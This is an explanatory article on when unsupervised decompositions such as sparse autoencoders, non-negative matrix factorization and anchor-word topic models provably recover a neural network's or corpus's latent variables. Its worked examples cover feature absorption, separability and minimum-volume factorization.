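# When unsupervised decomposition recovers a neural network's internal variables

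## What it means to recover a network's internal variables

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A language model produces hundreds or thousands of these numbers for every word it reads. Together they carry information about the text, such as that it is about tennis or written in French, but a single number rarely stands for a single fact. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, therefore try to re-express the activations as quantities that each have one meaning. Much of this work uses no labels. An algorithm splits each list in a large collection into components, and researchers then name a component by looking at which inputs activate it.

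Here, a latent variable is a quantity that actually generated the activations, such as "the text is about tennis", and a component is whatever the algorithm returns. To name a component "tennis" is to claim that it is that latent variable. Whether this claim can be right depends first on when a product of two matrices determines its factors, a mathematical question much older than language models.

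### Activations as sums of directions

The matrices come from an assumption about how networks store information. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each latent variable as a direction in the space of activations, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation. The activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its variable on the given input. Word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words, gave an early hint of this. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

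Stack the activations for many inputs side by side and the assumption becomes

X = AZ.

In the model X = AZ, each column of X is the activation for one input, and each column of A is the direction of one latent variable. Each column of Z is a code, which lists how much of each latent variable is present for that input. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, adds a constant offset, X = AZ + μ, which changes little. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, regard the model as a useful approximation of real networks that holds in some settings and fails in others.

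Elhage and colleagues use word embeddings to argue for treating directions, rather than individual numbers (the neurons), as the variables. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that read the embeddings by M⁻¹, the model behaves exactly as before although every individual number has changed, so the original axes can't have mattered. The argument fails where the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, because that singles out the axes. Even there, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

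One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more latent variables than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a tiny network trained to compress five variables into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the variables were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the variables were mostly zero, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

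*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with two independent variables, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A single number, the first variable minus the second, stores both. A value of +1 means that the first is on, and −1 means that the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on and cancel, which happens with probability p². If each variable is on for 5% of inputs, both are on for one input in 400, and a decoder that reads the positive and negative parts separately accounts for about 95% of the variance of each variable. The best linear decoder accounts for half, no matter how rarely the variables are on.

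### Why the product does not fix its factors

Superposition makes recovery harder, but the basic difficulty exists without it. For example, a two-dimensional layer might have two latent variables, "about tennis" with direction (2, 0) and "in French" with direction (1, 1). The table gives three texts, their activations, and two ways of writing those activations as codes.

| Text | Activation | Code using (2, 0) and (1, 1) | Code using (2, 0) and (3, 1) |
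|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis, in English | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cooking, in French | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Tennis, in French | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both sets of codes rebuild every activation perfectly. The directions in the last column came from multiplying A by the matrix R with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which leaves the first direction alone and replaces the second with the sum of the two. The inverse R⁻¹ makes up for this by subtracting the second entry of each code from the first. In general, for any invertible R,

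X = AZ = (AR)(R⁻¹Z),

because R and R⁻¹ cancel in the middle. More data does not help, since the same R works for every further input. Nor does a better fit, since the error is already zero. The equation X = AZ alone never fixes A.

When there are more latent variables than dimensions, even knowing A may not be enough to determine the codes. Shi and colleagues place three directions in a plane at 120° to one another. These directions add up to zero, so an input with all three variables equally active gives the same activation as an input with none active, and no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

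Every recovery result therefore adds a condition on A, on Z or on both, and then proves that the only matrices R still allowed are those that reorder or rescale the components. That ambiguity always remains, because one can double a direction and halve its coefficients, or list the components in another order, without changing the product. The factorization is identifiable when this is the only ambiguity left.

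Supervised learning can also recover a mixture of the latent variables without separating them. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, proved that if a supervised network has at least as many dimensions as there are latent variables, its optimal representation is linear in those variables, so X = AZ with A unknown. To recover the individual variables, they needed further conditions, such as non-negative activations together with a penalty on total activity.

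### Decompositions as restrictions

The standard decompositions differ in which condition they add. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires directions at right angles to one another, each chosen in turn to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. This usually gives a single answer, but it is unique because of a convention that may have nothing to do with how the data arose. In the example, the true directions are 45° apart, so PCA could not return both of them on any data.

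Independent component analysis (ICA) requires the codes, or latent variables, to be statistically independent. Independence alone is not enough to recover them, because independent Gaussian variables of equal variance remain independent and Gaussian after any rotation, so the data cannot show which rotation is correct. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces this problem to classical factor analysis, where it is called factor rotation. The ambiguity disappears if the independent variables are not Gaussian. For the noiseless case with as many variables as dimensions, Forré derives recovery up to order, scale, sign and a constant shift. This result still requires independence, which is a strong assumption for variables like "tennis" and "Wimbledon" that tend to occur together.

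Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every entry of A and Z to be zero or more, so parts can add but not cancel. Because activations are often negative, work on networks tends to use semi-NMF, which requires only the codes to be non-negative. In the table, non-negativity rules out the rival in the last column, which needs a coefficient of −1. It still allows a factorization with the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) as directions and the activations themselves as codes, since every entry is non-negative.

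Dictionary learning looks for sparse codes, which have few non-zero entries, and allows the dictionary (the set of learned directions) to contain more directions than the space has dimensions. This makes it the natural choice under superposition. Sparsity alone does not identify the true codes in the example either, since they and the rival codes in the table both have four non-zero entries, compared with five for the plain axes.

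Only the true directions, however, satisfy both conditions. With two directions and non-negative codes, every activation must lie in the wedge between the directions, so the wedge must stretch at least from (2, 0) to (1, 1). If it stretches any further, a text at one of those points needs both components when one would have been enough. This argument depends on the fact that each variable appears alone in at least one text. Much of the theory of non-negative factorization relies on conditions of this kind, the best known of which is separability.

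The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the version of dictionary learning that interpretability researchers mostly use. It is a small network with two parts. An encoder computes the code from an activation x in one step,

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W is a learned matrix, and b and c are learned offsets. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + b, where the columns of D are the learned directions. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

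‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the code's entries, multiplied by a number λ that sets the price of activity. This sum stands in for the count of non-zero entries, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The columns of D must have length one, or training could shrink the codes and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. (Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest entries.)

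Classical dictionary learning solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation, which is slow. Bricken and colleagues chose a faster encoder partly so that they could train on eight billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. They also worried that a stronger method might recover variables that the network itself cannot access.

### Dogs and labradors

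The conditions that singled out the right answer above can also single out a wrong one. Suppose "mentions a dog" replaces tennis and "mentions a labrador" replaces French. A text about a poodle has activation (2, 0), and a text about a labrador has (3, 1), since a labrador is also a dog. The middle row of the table no longer occurs, because no text mentions a labrador without mentioning a dog. Now the rival directions (2, 0) and (3, 1) give the poodle the code (1, 0) and the labrador the code (0, 1). These codes have no negative entries, and each text needs only one component, whereas the labrador needs two under the true directions. The SAE's penalty is also lower for the rival. With directions of length one, the penalty for the labrador text is about 3.41 under the true dictionary and 3.16 under the rival.

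Absorption occurs when a general component fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific component represents the general feature there instead. For example, the "dog" component does not activate on labradors because the "labrador" component's direction already includes the dog direction. Someone who monitors a model through its "dog" component will therefore miss every labrador, and someone who suppresses that component to stop the model from discussing dogs will not stop it from discussing labradors.

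A merge, or conjunction, is a single component that represents two or more latent variables occurring together. If every dog in the data were a labrador, one component along (3, 1) would reconstruct every activation, and the activations would not show that there were two variables. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that when two variables always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

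Conversely, a split spreads one latent variable over several components. For example, a larger dictionary might have components for "labrador", "poodle" and "terrier" but none for "dog".

These labels overlap. The absorbing "labrador" component is also a merge of dog and labrador, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the pieces is "a dog of none of the listed breeds". The rival dictionary is also not obviously wrong about any particular network. A network that stored labradors and other dogs as two separate variables, with directions (3, 1) and (2, 0), would produce exactly the same activations, and the rival dictionary would be correct for that network. Dorrell asks how to tell whether an odd component reflects the network or the decomposition method.

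### Four questions about recovery

A claim to have recovered a network's variables can be wrong in several ways, and evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

Whether the true factors are the only exact solution depends on the data and the restriction, not on the algorithm. They are the only exact solution in the tennis example when the codes are non-negative and have the fewest possible non-zero entries, but not in the dog example.

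The true factors need not minimise the training loss, even when they are the only exact solution, because an SAE trades some accuracy for a smaller penalty. Suppose a single variable is active with strength s along a direction of length one, and the dictionary contains that direction. The loss for a code z is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2 (or at zero, if s is smaller than λ/2). The best code under the loss is therefore always a little smaller than s. This shrinkage is harmless if the SAE still learns the right directions, but the labrador arithmetic suggests that sometimes it will not.

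Training may not reach the minimum, because the loss has many local minima. Even with a perfect dictionary, an encoder with one matrix and one ReLU may be unable to compute the best code. Dorrell therefore studies the ideal optimum separately from what a standard SAE encoder learns. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign. This is weaker than recovering the truth, but it can be measured without knowing the truth. It is also a prerequisite for recovery, since two runs that disagree cannot both be right. Agreement doesn't prove recovery, because both runs may show the same feature absorption.

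The theorems do not establish whether the network uses the variables found. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a variable on six levels, with separate levels for reading its value from the activations, identifying its direction and showing that it affects behaviour. Being able to read a variable does not show that the network uses it, since a linear decoder can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact. To show use, one has to intervene by changing a component and observing the output. But a component could pass that test without being a latent variable. For example, turning up a component that merges "dog" and "labrador" might well make a model write about dogs.

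## When a non-negative factorization has only one solution

In the tennis example, requiring non-negative codes ruled out one rival but not all of them, and ruling out the others required sparsity. Sometimes non-negativity is enough on its own. Most of the theory concerns NMF rather than semi-NMF, the version that suits activations with negative entries. The geometry is easiest to see for NMF, and an important part of it still holds when the directions in A can have entries of any sign.

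### Fitting a cone around the data

The cone of a set of directions contains every sum of those directions with non-negative weights. It starts at the origin, and its edges run along the directions. In NMF, every column of X is such a sum of the columns of A, so the data lie inside the cone of A. The columns of A are also non-negative, so the cone lies inside the region where every coordinate is zero or more. Conversely, any cone with r edges that contains the data and stays inside this region gives a factorization with r components. Rescaling a direction only moves it along its edge, so if the directions are linearly independent, the factorization is identifiable when only one such cone exists.

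In two dimensions the cone is a wedge. Take two activations, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). The table shows three wedges that contain both.

| Directions | Code of (0.7, 0.3) | Code of (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

There are infinitely many others. One edge can point anywhere from (0.7, 0.3) to the horizontal axis, and the other anywhere from (0.3, 0.7) to the vertical axis.

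The same thing happens with real data. *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (Qi, van der Heijden and Prins, 2025) uses a survey in which men and women rated their own health. Men gave 54.8% of the "very good" answers and 37.9% of the "very bad" ones, with the other answers in between. Any two latent groups can reproduce these proportions exactly as long as one is at least 54.8% male and the other at most 37.9% male, so the proportions don't determine a single solution.

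If we add activations at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the wedge has to reach both axes and can't go past either, so only the full quadrant is left. If we add only (1, 0), that direction is fixed but the other can still vary. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, study this intermediate case, in which the data determine some columns of a factor but not the rest.

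Gillis and Rajkó show that, in any number of dimensions, a factorization with two components is unique exactly when each component has a pure input, on which only it is active, and an anchor, a dimension that only it affects. For three or more components, nobody has found a comparable condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

There is a useful necessary condition, though. Call the set of inputs on which a variable is active its support. If the factorization is unique, no variable's support contains another's. The same must hold for the sets of dimensions that the directions touch. The dogs and labradors of the previous section break this rule, because every text about a labrador is also about a dog. Write d and l for the two coefficients. Then

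(2, 0)d + (1, 1)l = (2, 0)(d − εl) + (1 + 2ε, 1)l.

Since l equals 1 only when d does, the new coefficient d − εl is non-negative for every ε from 0 to 1. At ε = 1 the directions are (2, 0) and (3, 1), which is the dictionary with absorption. Absorption is therefore one end of a continuous range of exact solutions, and the non-negativity constraint rules out none of them.

### Donoho and Stodden's theorem

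The first uniqueness theorem for NMF came from Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* They had in mind images made of parts, such as a stick figure whose limbs move. Each component should be one limb in one position, so P limbs with K positions each give r = PK components. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Generative model.** Every image is a sum of non-negative components with non-negative weights.
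- **Separability.** For each limb position there is a pixel that lights up only when the limb is in that position.
- **Complete factorial sampling.** The data contain all K^P combinations of positions.

According to the theorem, under these conditions only one cone with r edges contains the images and lies in the non-negative part of the space that the components span.

Under separability, the brightness of each anchor pixel equals the weight of its component (up to scale), so any combination of the components with non-negative pixels also has non-negative weights. The true cone therefore contains every such combination, and the cone of any other factorization would have to be a smaller one inside it. Complete sampling is supposed to rule this out by putting images on every face of the true cone. For instance, the face for "left arm raised" contains all the images in which the left arm is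 in another position.

Donoho and Stodden's conclusion that any NMF with r components must recover the limb positions is a little too strong. Their proof requires r − 1 linearly independent images on each face, but each limb is always in exactly one position, so the weights for each limb's positions add up to the same total. With four limbs and four positions each, the images therefore span only 13 dimensions, not 16.

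The gap matters in at least one small case. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) uses, for another purpose, a matrix that we can read as four images of four pixels: (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One limb lights pixel 1 or pixel 4, the other lights pixel 2 or pixel 3, and all four combinations occur. All three conditions hold, yet there are two factorizations with four components, one using single pixels as components and the other using whole images. The first and last images have the same sum as the middle two, so the whole images are linearly dependent, and requiring linearly independent components would exclude them. Bigger figures have far more images than limb positions, so using whole images as components would also require far more components.

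Donoho and Stodden tested their theory on a bigger figure they called the Swimmer. It has a torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each. Each limb can take four positions, which makes 256 images of 32 × 32 pixels. They ran existing NMF code and recovered all 16 limb positions. The torso is in every image, which violates their conditions. The code did not separate it cleanly and left "ghosts of the torso" in several of the limb components.

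The ghosts appear because the limb components can absorb the torso. Every image shows the left arm in exactly one of its four positions, so if we add the torso to all four left-arm components, we reproduce every image perfectly without a torso component. We could also add the torso to a leg's components, or divide its brightness among the limbs. Adding a seventeenth component would not make the factorization unique, because the torso is present in every image where any limb component appears, and any limb's components could still include part of the torso's brightness.

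### Anchors and pure inputs together

The Swimmer has anchor pixels but no pure inputs, because every image shows four limbs. The opposite case, with pure inputs but no anchors, is common in the literature, and its guarantee is easy to overstate. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (Saha, Barbarino and Gillis, 2025) states that if every variable has a pure input, the factorization is unique among factorizations with that property. In the last row of the first table, both activations are pure inputs, yet the other two rows also fit the data. Qi and colleagues don't spell out the restriction to such factorizations when they state the theorem, but the theorem needs it.

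If every variable has both an anchor and a pure input, the factorization is two-sided separable, and it is unique without qualification. In *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering*, Wang and Yuan (2026) studied the more general problem of factoring arrays with more than two indices. Their uniqueness criterion combines the dimensions that the components span with the constraints from their supports. They proved that, for an ordinary matrix, this criterion holds exactly when the factorization is two-sided separable.

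They also showed that one can check this from X alone, by looking for r dimensions and r inputs such that each chosen dimension is positive on its own chosen input and zero on the other chosen inputs. After reordering its rows and columns, X then contains an r × r diagonal block with a positive diagonal. Here is an example with two components.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
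| Dimension 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dimension 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The first two dimensions and the first two inputs form the block. Each component is the column through its diagonal entry times the row through that entry, divided by the entry. The first component has direction (1, 0, 2) and coefficients 1, 0 and 1 on the three inputs. The second has direction (0, 1, 1) and coefficients 0, 1 and 1.

The pattern works because non-negative terms cannot cancel. A zero at dimension 1 and input 2 means that no component both has weight on that dimension and is active on that input. Each positive diagonal entry needs a component that does both for its own dimension and input, and one component can't account for two diagonal entries without making an off-diagonal entry positive. Since there are r components and r diagonal entries, each component accounts for exactly one. The zeros then make the chosen dimensions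 anchors and the chosen inputs pure. The test requires knowing r. It also requires exact zeros, so it applies to idealised data rather than noisy measurements.

### The sufficiently scattered condition

Two-sided separability is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Laurberg and colleagues give an example with three variables and six inputs. On each input, one variable has strength 1, another has strength α, and the third is absent. The six inputs cover each ordered pair of variables once. The six dimensions of A follow the same scheme, so there are no pure inputs and no anchors. The factorization is still unique for α = 0.1 and 0.3, but not for 0.5 or 0.7.

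At α = 0.3, every entry of X is also positive. Donoho and Stodden had argued that strictly positive data always allow many factorizations, but their construction uses as many components as dimensions. It therefore doesn't cover the example from Laurberg and colleagues, which has three components in six dimensions.

What decides such cases is how widely the codes spread. A matrix of codes Z with r rows is sufficiently scattered if it meets two requirements. First, the cone of its columns must contain every vector x with

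x₁ + … + x_r ≥ √(r − 1) ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of x. These vectors form a round "ice-cream" cone that just touches each face of the non-negative region. Second, the cone of the codes must not fit inside any rotated or reflected copy of the non-negative region, apart from the region itself.

With three variables we can draw this. Rescale each code so that its entries add up to 1, and the codes become points in a triangle whose corners are the pure inputs. Separability means that there is a code at every corner. The scattered condition only requires the polygon around the codes to contain the circle inscribed in the triangle, which touches each side at its midpoint. In the example of Laurberg and colleagues there are two codes on each side, and the polygon cuts off the corners. A little trigonometry shows that the cuts miss the circle when α is below ½. At exactly ½ they touch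 it, and the second requirement fails because the six codes fit inside a reflected triangle. This agrees with the values of α for which they found one solution or several. (With only two variables, the scattered condition and separability are the same thing.)

The survey *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) gives the corresponding theorem, which Huang and colleagues proved in 2014. NMF has a unique solution if the columns of Z and the rows of A are both sufficiently scattered.

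The condition requires each variable to be absent from at least r − 1 inputs. According to the survey, having that many zeros per variable is nearly always enough for random codes, but the zeros in those experiments fell at random positions, which they don't in text. The circle touches the side opposite a corner at the point where that corner's variable is off and all the others are equally on. To reach this point, the data must contain, for any two variables, some input with the first on and the second off. "Labrador" and "dog" fail this requirement however much text there is, because any input about a Labrador is also about a dog. There is also no efficient general way to check the condition, even for someone who knows Z.

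### Choosing the smallest cone

Huang's theorem also needs zeros in the directions, but in many applications they have none. For example, the light spectrum of a mineral is often positive at every wavelength. The cone can then always be widened slightly without leaving the non-negative region, so the region doesn't determine the cone. If the directions may be negative, there is no outer boundary.

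In 1994 Craig, who worked on remote sensing, proposed a different way of picking a solution, which is to take the smallest shape that encloses the data. In its modern form, minimum-volume NMF looks for the A and Z that minimise

det(AᵀA)

subject to X = AZ and Z ≥ 0, with the coefficients of each variable adding up to 1 over the data. The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the directions span. Without the last condition, one could make the volume as small as one liked by shrinking A and inflating Z. If the columns of A are linearly independent and Z is sufficiently scattered, the minimum is the true factorization, up to order and scale.

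The signs in A don't matter, because the proof uses the spread of the codes and assumes nothing about A except that its directions are independent. Any rival factorization has the form AR and R⁻¹Z, so its volume is |det R| times the true volume. Let q be a row of R⁻¹. The rival's codes are non-negative, so q·z ≥ 0 for every true code z. Because the true codes cover the ice-cream cone, the entries of q must add up to at least ‖q‖. The scaling condition makes them add up to exactly 1. Every row of R⁻¹ therefore has length at most 1, so |det R⁻¹| is at most 1 and |det R| is at least 1. No rival has a smaller volume, and the second half of the scattered condition rules out ties.

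The survey includes a simulation with 3 to 15 components and three kinds of A: one with about a third of its entries zero, one with all entries positive, and one with Gaussian entries of both signs. Plain NMF recovered the codes only for the first kind. Minimum volume with the scaling above worked for all three. An older version, which instead makes each input's code add up to 1, failed when A was Gaussian, because one can arrange that scaling from the data only when A is non-negative.

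Minimum volume favors the tightest cone that contains the data, so it returns the wrong directions when the true cone is wider. Given only (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), it returns those two points as the directions, even if the true ones were (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). It also favors dictionaries with absorption. For one text about a poodle and one about a labrador, the true dictionary spans an area of 4 after scaling, while the dictionary with absorption, whose directions are (2, 0) and (3, 1), spans an area of 2.

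### Noise

All of this assumes that X = AZ holds exactly. For plain NMF, Laurberg and colleagues proved that if a matrix has a unique factorization, small enough noise causes only small errors in the factors, but their theorem gives no rate. Whether minimum-volume NMF is also robust to noise was an open question until Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) answered it in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*.

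The scattered condition alone is not enough here. However small the noise, some data sets satisfy the condition and still have a minimum-volume solution far from the truth, because their codes clear the circle by almost nothing. Barbarino and colleagues therefore ask for a margin. They replace √(r − 1) in the formula with a smaller number p, so that the codes have to cover every non-negative x with

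x₁ + … + x_r ≥ p‖x‖.

At p = 1 this is the whole non-negative region, and the condition becomes separability. Suppose that each activation is off by at most ε and each code sums to 1. If 1 ≤ p < √(r − 1) and ε is small enough, the minimum-volume solution recovers the directions to within an error that shrinks like √ε. When p is very close to 1, the error is the sum of a term proportional to ε and a term for the missing pure inputs.

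Requiring the noise to be "small enough" is a serious restriction. The general theorem's upper bound on the noise has r^(9/2) in its denominator, and it falls to zero as p approaches √(r − 1) or as the directions approach linear dependence. This is a worst-case bound, so recovery may tolerate more noise in practice, but for thousands of components the theorem guarantees very little.

### Independent directions and hard problems

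Nearly every result above needs linearly independent directions. In Donoho and Stodden's theorem, separability implies that the directions are independent. Gillis and Rajkó assume that the number of components equals the rank of X. In the minimum-volume case, det(AᵀA) would be zero if the directions were dependent. An m-dimensional space contains at most m independent directions, so these theorems cover at most as many latent variables as dimensions. They don't cover superposition or the overcomplete dictionaries that people use to undo it.

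Laurberg and colleagues point out that when there are more components than the rank of X, two solutions need not be related by an invertible matrix R, as the theory assumes from the start. In their example of four-pixel images, no invertible matrix turns the four single pixels into the four whole images, because the pixels are linearly independent and the images are not.

The one partial exception is when every variable has a pure input. Saha and colleagues note that it is then enough for the cone of the data to have r edges. A cone in three dimensions with a square cross-section has four edges, so one could find four directions from their pure inputs. The codes would still be ambiguous, because a point at the centre of the square could be an equal mix of either pair of opposite corners.

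Even a unique solution can be hard to find. Deciding whether a matrix has an exact NMF with r components is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that have no known ones. For any fixed r, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time, but the exponent must grow at least roughly in proportion to r unless the logic problem 3-SAT is much easier than most experts believe. In practice, programs improve A and Z in turn and may stop at a local optimum. Separability removes this difficulty because, if every variable has a pure input, the directions are already among the columns of X, and an algorithm can find them in polynomial time by identifying the columns at the edges of the cone. Anchor-word algorithms for topic models rely on this.

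## How topic models are recovered from anchor words

A topic model treats each document in a collection as a mixture of topics, combined in that document's own proportions. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. An article about laws on retirement accounts might be 70% politics and 30% personal finance. The model generates each word by drawing a topic according to the document's proportions and then drawing a word from that topic. It ignores word order and uses only how often each word occurs.

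In X = AZ, each column of X holds the word probabilities of one document, each column of A is a topic, and each column of Z gives one document's topic proportions. This is NMF with columns that add up to 1. Qi and colleagues proved that the basic topic model has a unique solution exactly when the corresponding NMF does, so the extra condition doesn't affect uniqueness.

In practice, we observe only a small sample of words from each column of X. The articles in a widely used *New York Times* collection, for example, average 298 words, from a vocabulary of about 15,000. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models*, point out that with so few words one cannot recover Z accurately, even knowing A. They instead recover A by pooling information from many documents.

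The method assumes that every topic has an anchor word, which has a positive probability in that topic and zero in all others. "Soccer" could be an anchor for sports. Any document that contains an anchor must include its topic, though most documents about the topic may not contain the anchor.

### The method on three words

The original algorithm solved a separate optimisation problem for every word in the vocabulary, which was too slow for real collections. *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2012) introduced a faster version. The following example, with three words and two equally common topics, shows how it works.

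| Topic | goal | win | vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Politics | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose "goal" is an anchor word for sport and "vote" for politics, while "win" belongs to both topics. Suppose also that two words from the same document come from the same topic 80% of the time. The algorithm receives only the documents and the number of topics.

It starts by counting which words occur together. Let Q be the matrix whose entry for words i and j is the probability that two words drawn from a random document are i and then j. If R is the matching matrix for topics, giving the probability that the two words come from topics k and l, then

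Q = ARAᵀ.

Each document gives only a rough estimate of Q, but the average over many documents converges to it.

Next, the algorithm divides each row of Q by its sum, which is the overall frequency of that row's word. The new row gives the probability of each second word given the first.

| First word | Frequency | Second word: goal | win | vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.480 | 0.120 |
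| win | 0.45 | 0.267 | 0.453 | 0.280 |
| vote | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.420 | 0.480 |

If the first word is "goal", it must have come from sport, so the row for "goal" is also the row for the topic sport. Likewise, the row for "vote" is the row for politics. "Win" comes from sport with probability 0.25/0.45 = 5/9 and from politics with probability 4/9, so its row must be 5/9 of the row for "goal" plus 4/9 of the row for "vote". This matches its first entry, 5/9 × 0.400 + 4/9 × 0.100 = 0.267.

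The same argument works for any number of words and topics. If we plot the rows as points, the anchor words are the corners of a shape that contains all the other points. To find the corners, the algorithm greedily takes the row farthest from the origin, then the row farthest from the line through the origin and that first row, and so on until it has one row for each topic. The farthest point is always a corner. In the example, the algorithm picks "vote" first and then "goal". With noisy data, a second pass drops each chosen row in turn and replaces it with the row farthest from the other chosen rows.

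The algorithm then looks for the mixture of anchor rows that comes closest to the row of each other word, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. For "win" it finds 5/9 and 4/9, which are the probabilities of the two topics given the word. A topic consists of the opposite probabilities, those of the words given the topic, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(win | sport) = (5/9 × 0.45) / (1 × 0.25 + 5/9 × 0.45 + 0 × 0.30) = 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5.

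This is the original value. The same calculation for politics gives 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. Once A is known, the equation Q = ARAᵀ also gives R, which shows how often the topics occur together.

### Topics that occur together

Every document in the example can mix topics. Two words from the same document would share a topic 80% of the time if, for instance, half of the documents were 89% sport and the other half were 11% sport. Earlier methods with comparable guarantees assumed that each document has only one topic.

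Topics may also be correlated, as long as R is not too close to singular. Arora and colleagues measure the distance from singularity by a number γ. To recover every entry of A to within ε, their algorithm needs a number of documents that grows like

a⁴ r⁶ log n / (ε² p⁶ γ² N),

where n is the size of the vocabulary, r the number of topics, N the length of a document and a the ratio between the most and least common topics. Every topic must have an anchor word with a probability of at least p. (A second expression, without ε, takes over if it is larger.) This is a worst-case bound, and a steep one, since halving p multiplies it by 64.

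Suppose now that every document mixes sport and politics almost equally, with half of the documents 57% sport and the other half 43%. Two words from the same document then share a topic only 51% of the time. The rows for "goal" and "vote" become (0.255, 0.451, 0.294) and (0.245, 0.449, 0.306), and an error of about 0.01 in the estimates can hide the difference. If every document is exactly half sport, all three rows equal (0.25, 0.45, 0.30). The two topics then merge into what looks like a single topic that uses all three words, even though both have anchors.

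*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm* (Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama, 2015) establishes exactly which correlations between topics make recovery impossible. It divides each entry of R by the frequencies of its two topics. An algorithm can recover the topics only if no row of the resulting matrix is a weighted sum of other rows, with positive or negative weights that add up to 1. If this holds and every topic has an anchor word, the paper's algorithm recovers the topics from enough documents.

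They also give an example in which anchor words are not enough. There are three topics, and in every document the third topic's share is the average of the other two shares. A word that appears only in the third topic then has the same frequency in every document as a word that appears in both of the first two topics at half the rate. All three topics can still have anchor words under either assignment, so no amount of text can determine which topics contain the word.

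When topics are more mildly correlated, they can still be recovered, but this takes more documents. Arora and colleagues fitted 100 topics to *New York Times* articles and used them to generate artificial documents, so that they knew the true topics. When they divided the topics into ten groups and correlated the topics within each group, the errors increased, but larger collections of documents reduced them. When they gave the algorithm the exact Q, the error was the same as without correlation.

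### Topics without an anchor

Even with the exact Q, that error was not zero, because some topics had no anchor word. When Arora and colleagues added an artificial anchor to each topic, the error fell nearly to zero.

In the small example, suppose that politicians also talk about goals, so that the politics topic becomes 0.1 for "goal", 0.4 for "win" and 0.5 for "vote". Sport no longer has an anchor, but "goal" is still the word most typical of sport, so its row remains a corner and the algorithm wrongly treats it as an anchor.

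| Topic | goal | win | vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, true and recovered | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Politics, true | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Politics, recovered | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

Sport lost its anchor word, but the error is in the recovered politics topic. The true politics topic is 20% sport and 80% recovered politics, so a document purely about politics appears to be 20% sport. This error can't be detected from the fit, because the recovered topics reproduce Q exactly.

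Whether this matters in practice depends on how often real topics lack anchors. Arora, Ge and colleagues fitted topics with Gibbs sampling, a standard method that doesn't assume anchors. They report in a later article, also called *Learning Topic Models*, that about 80% of these topics had anchor words, and they describe such fitted models as close to separable. The true topics of real articles are unknown, so this is evidence only about fitted topics.

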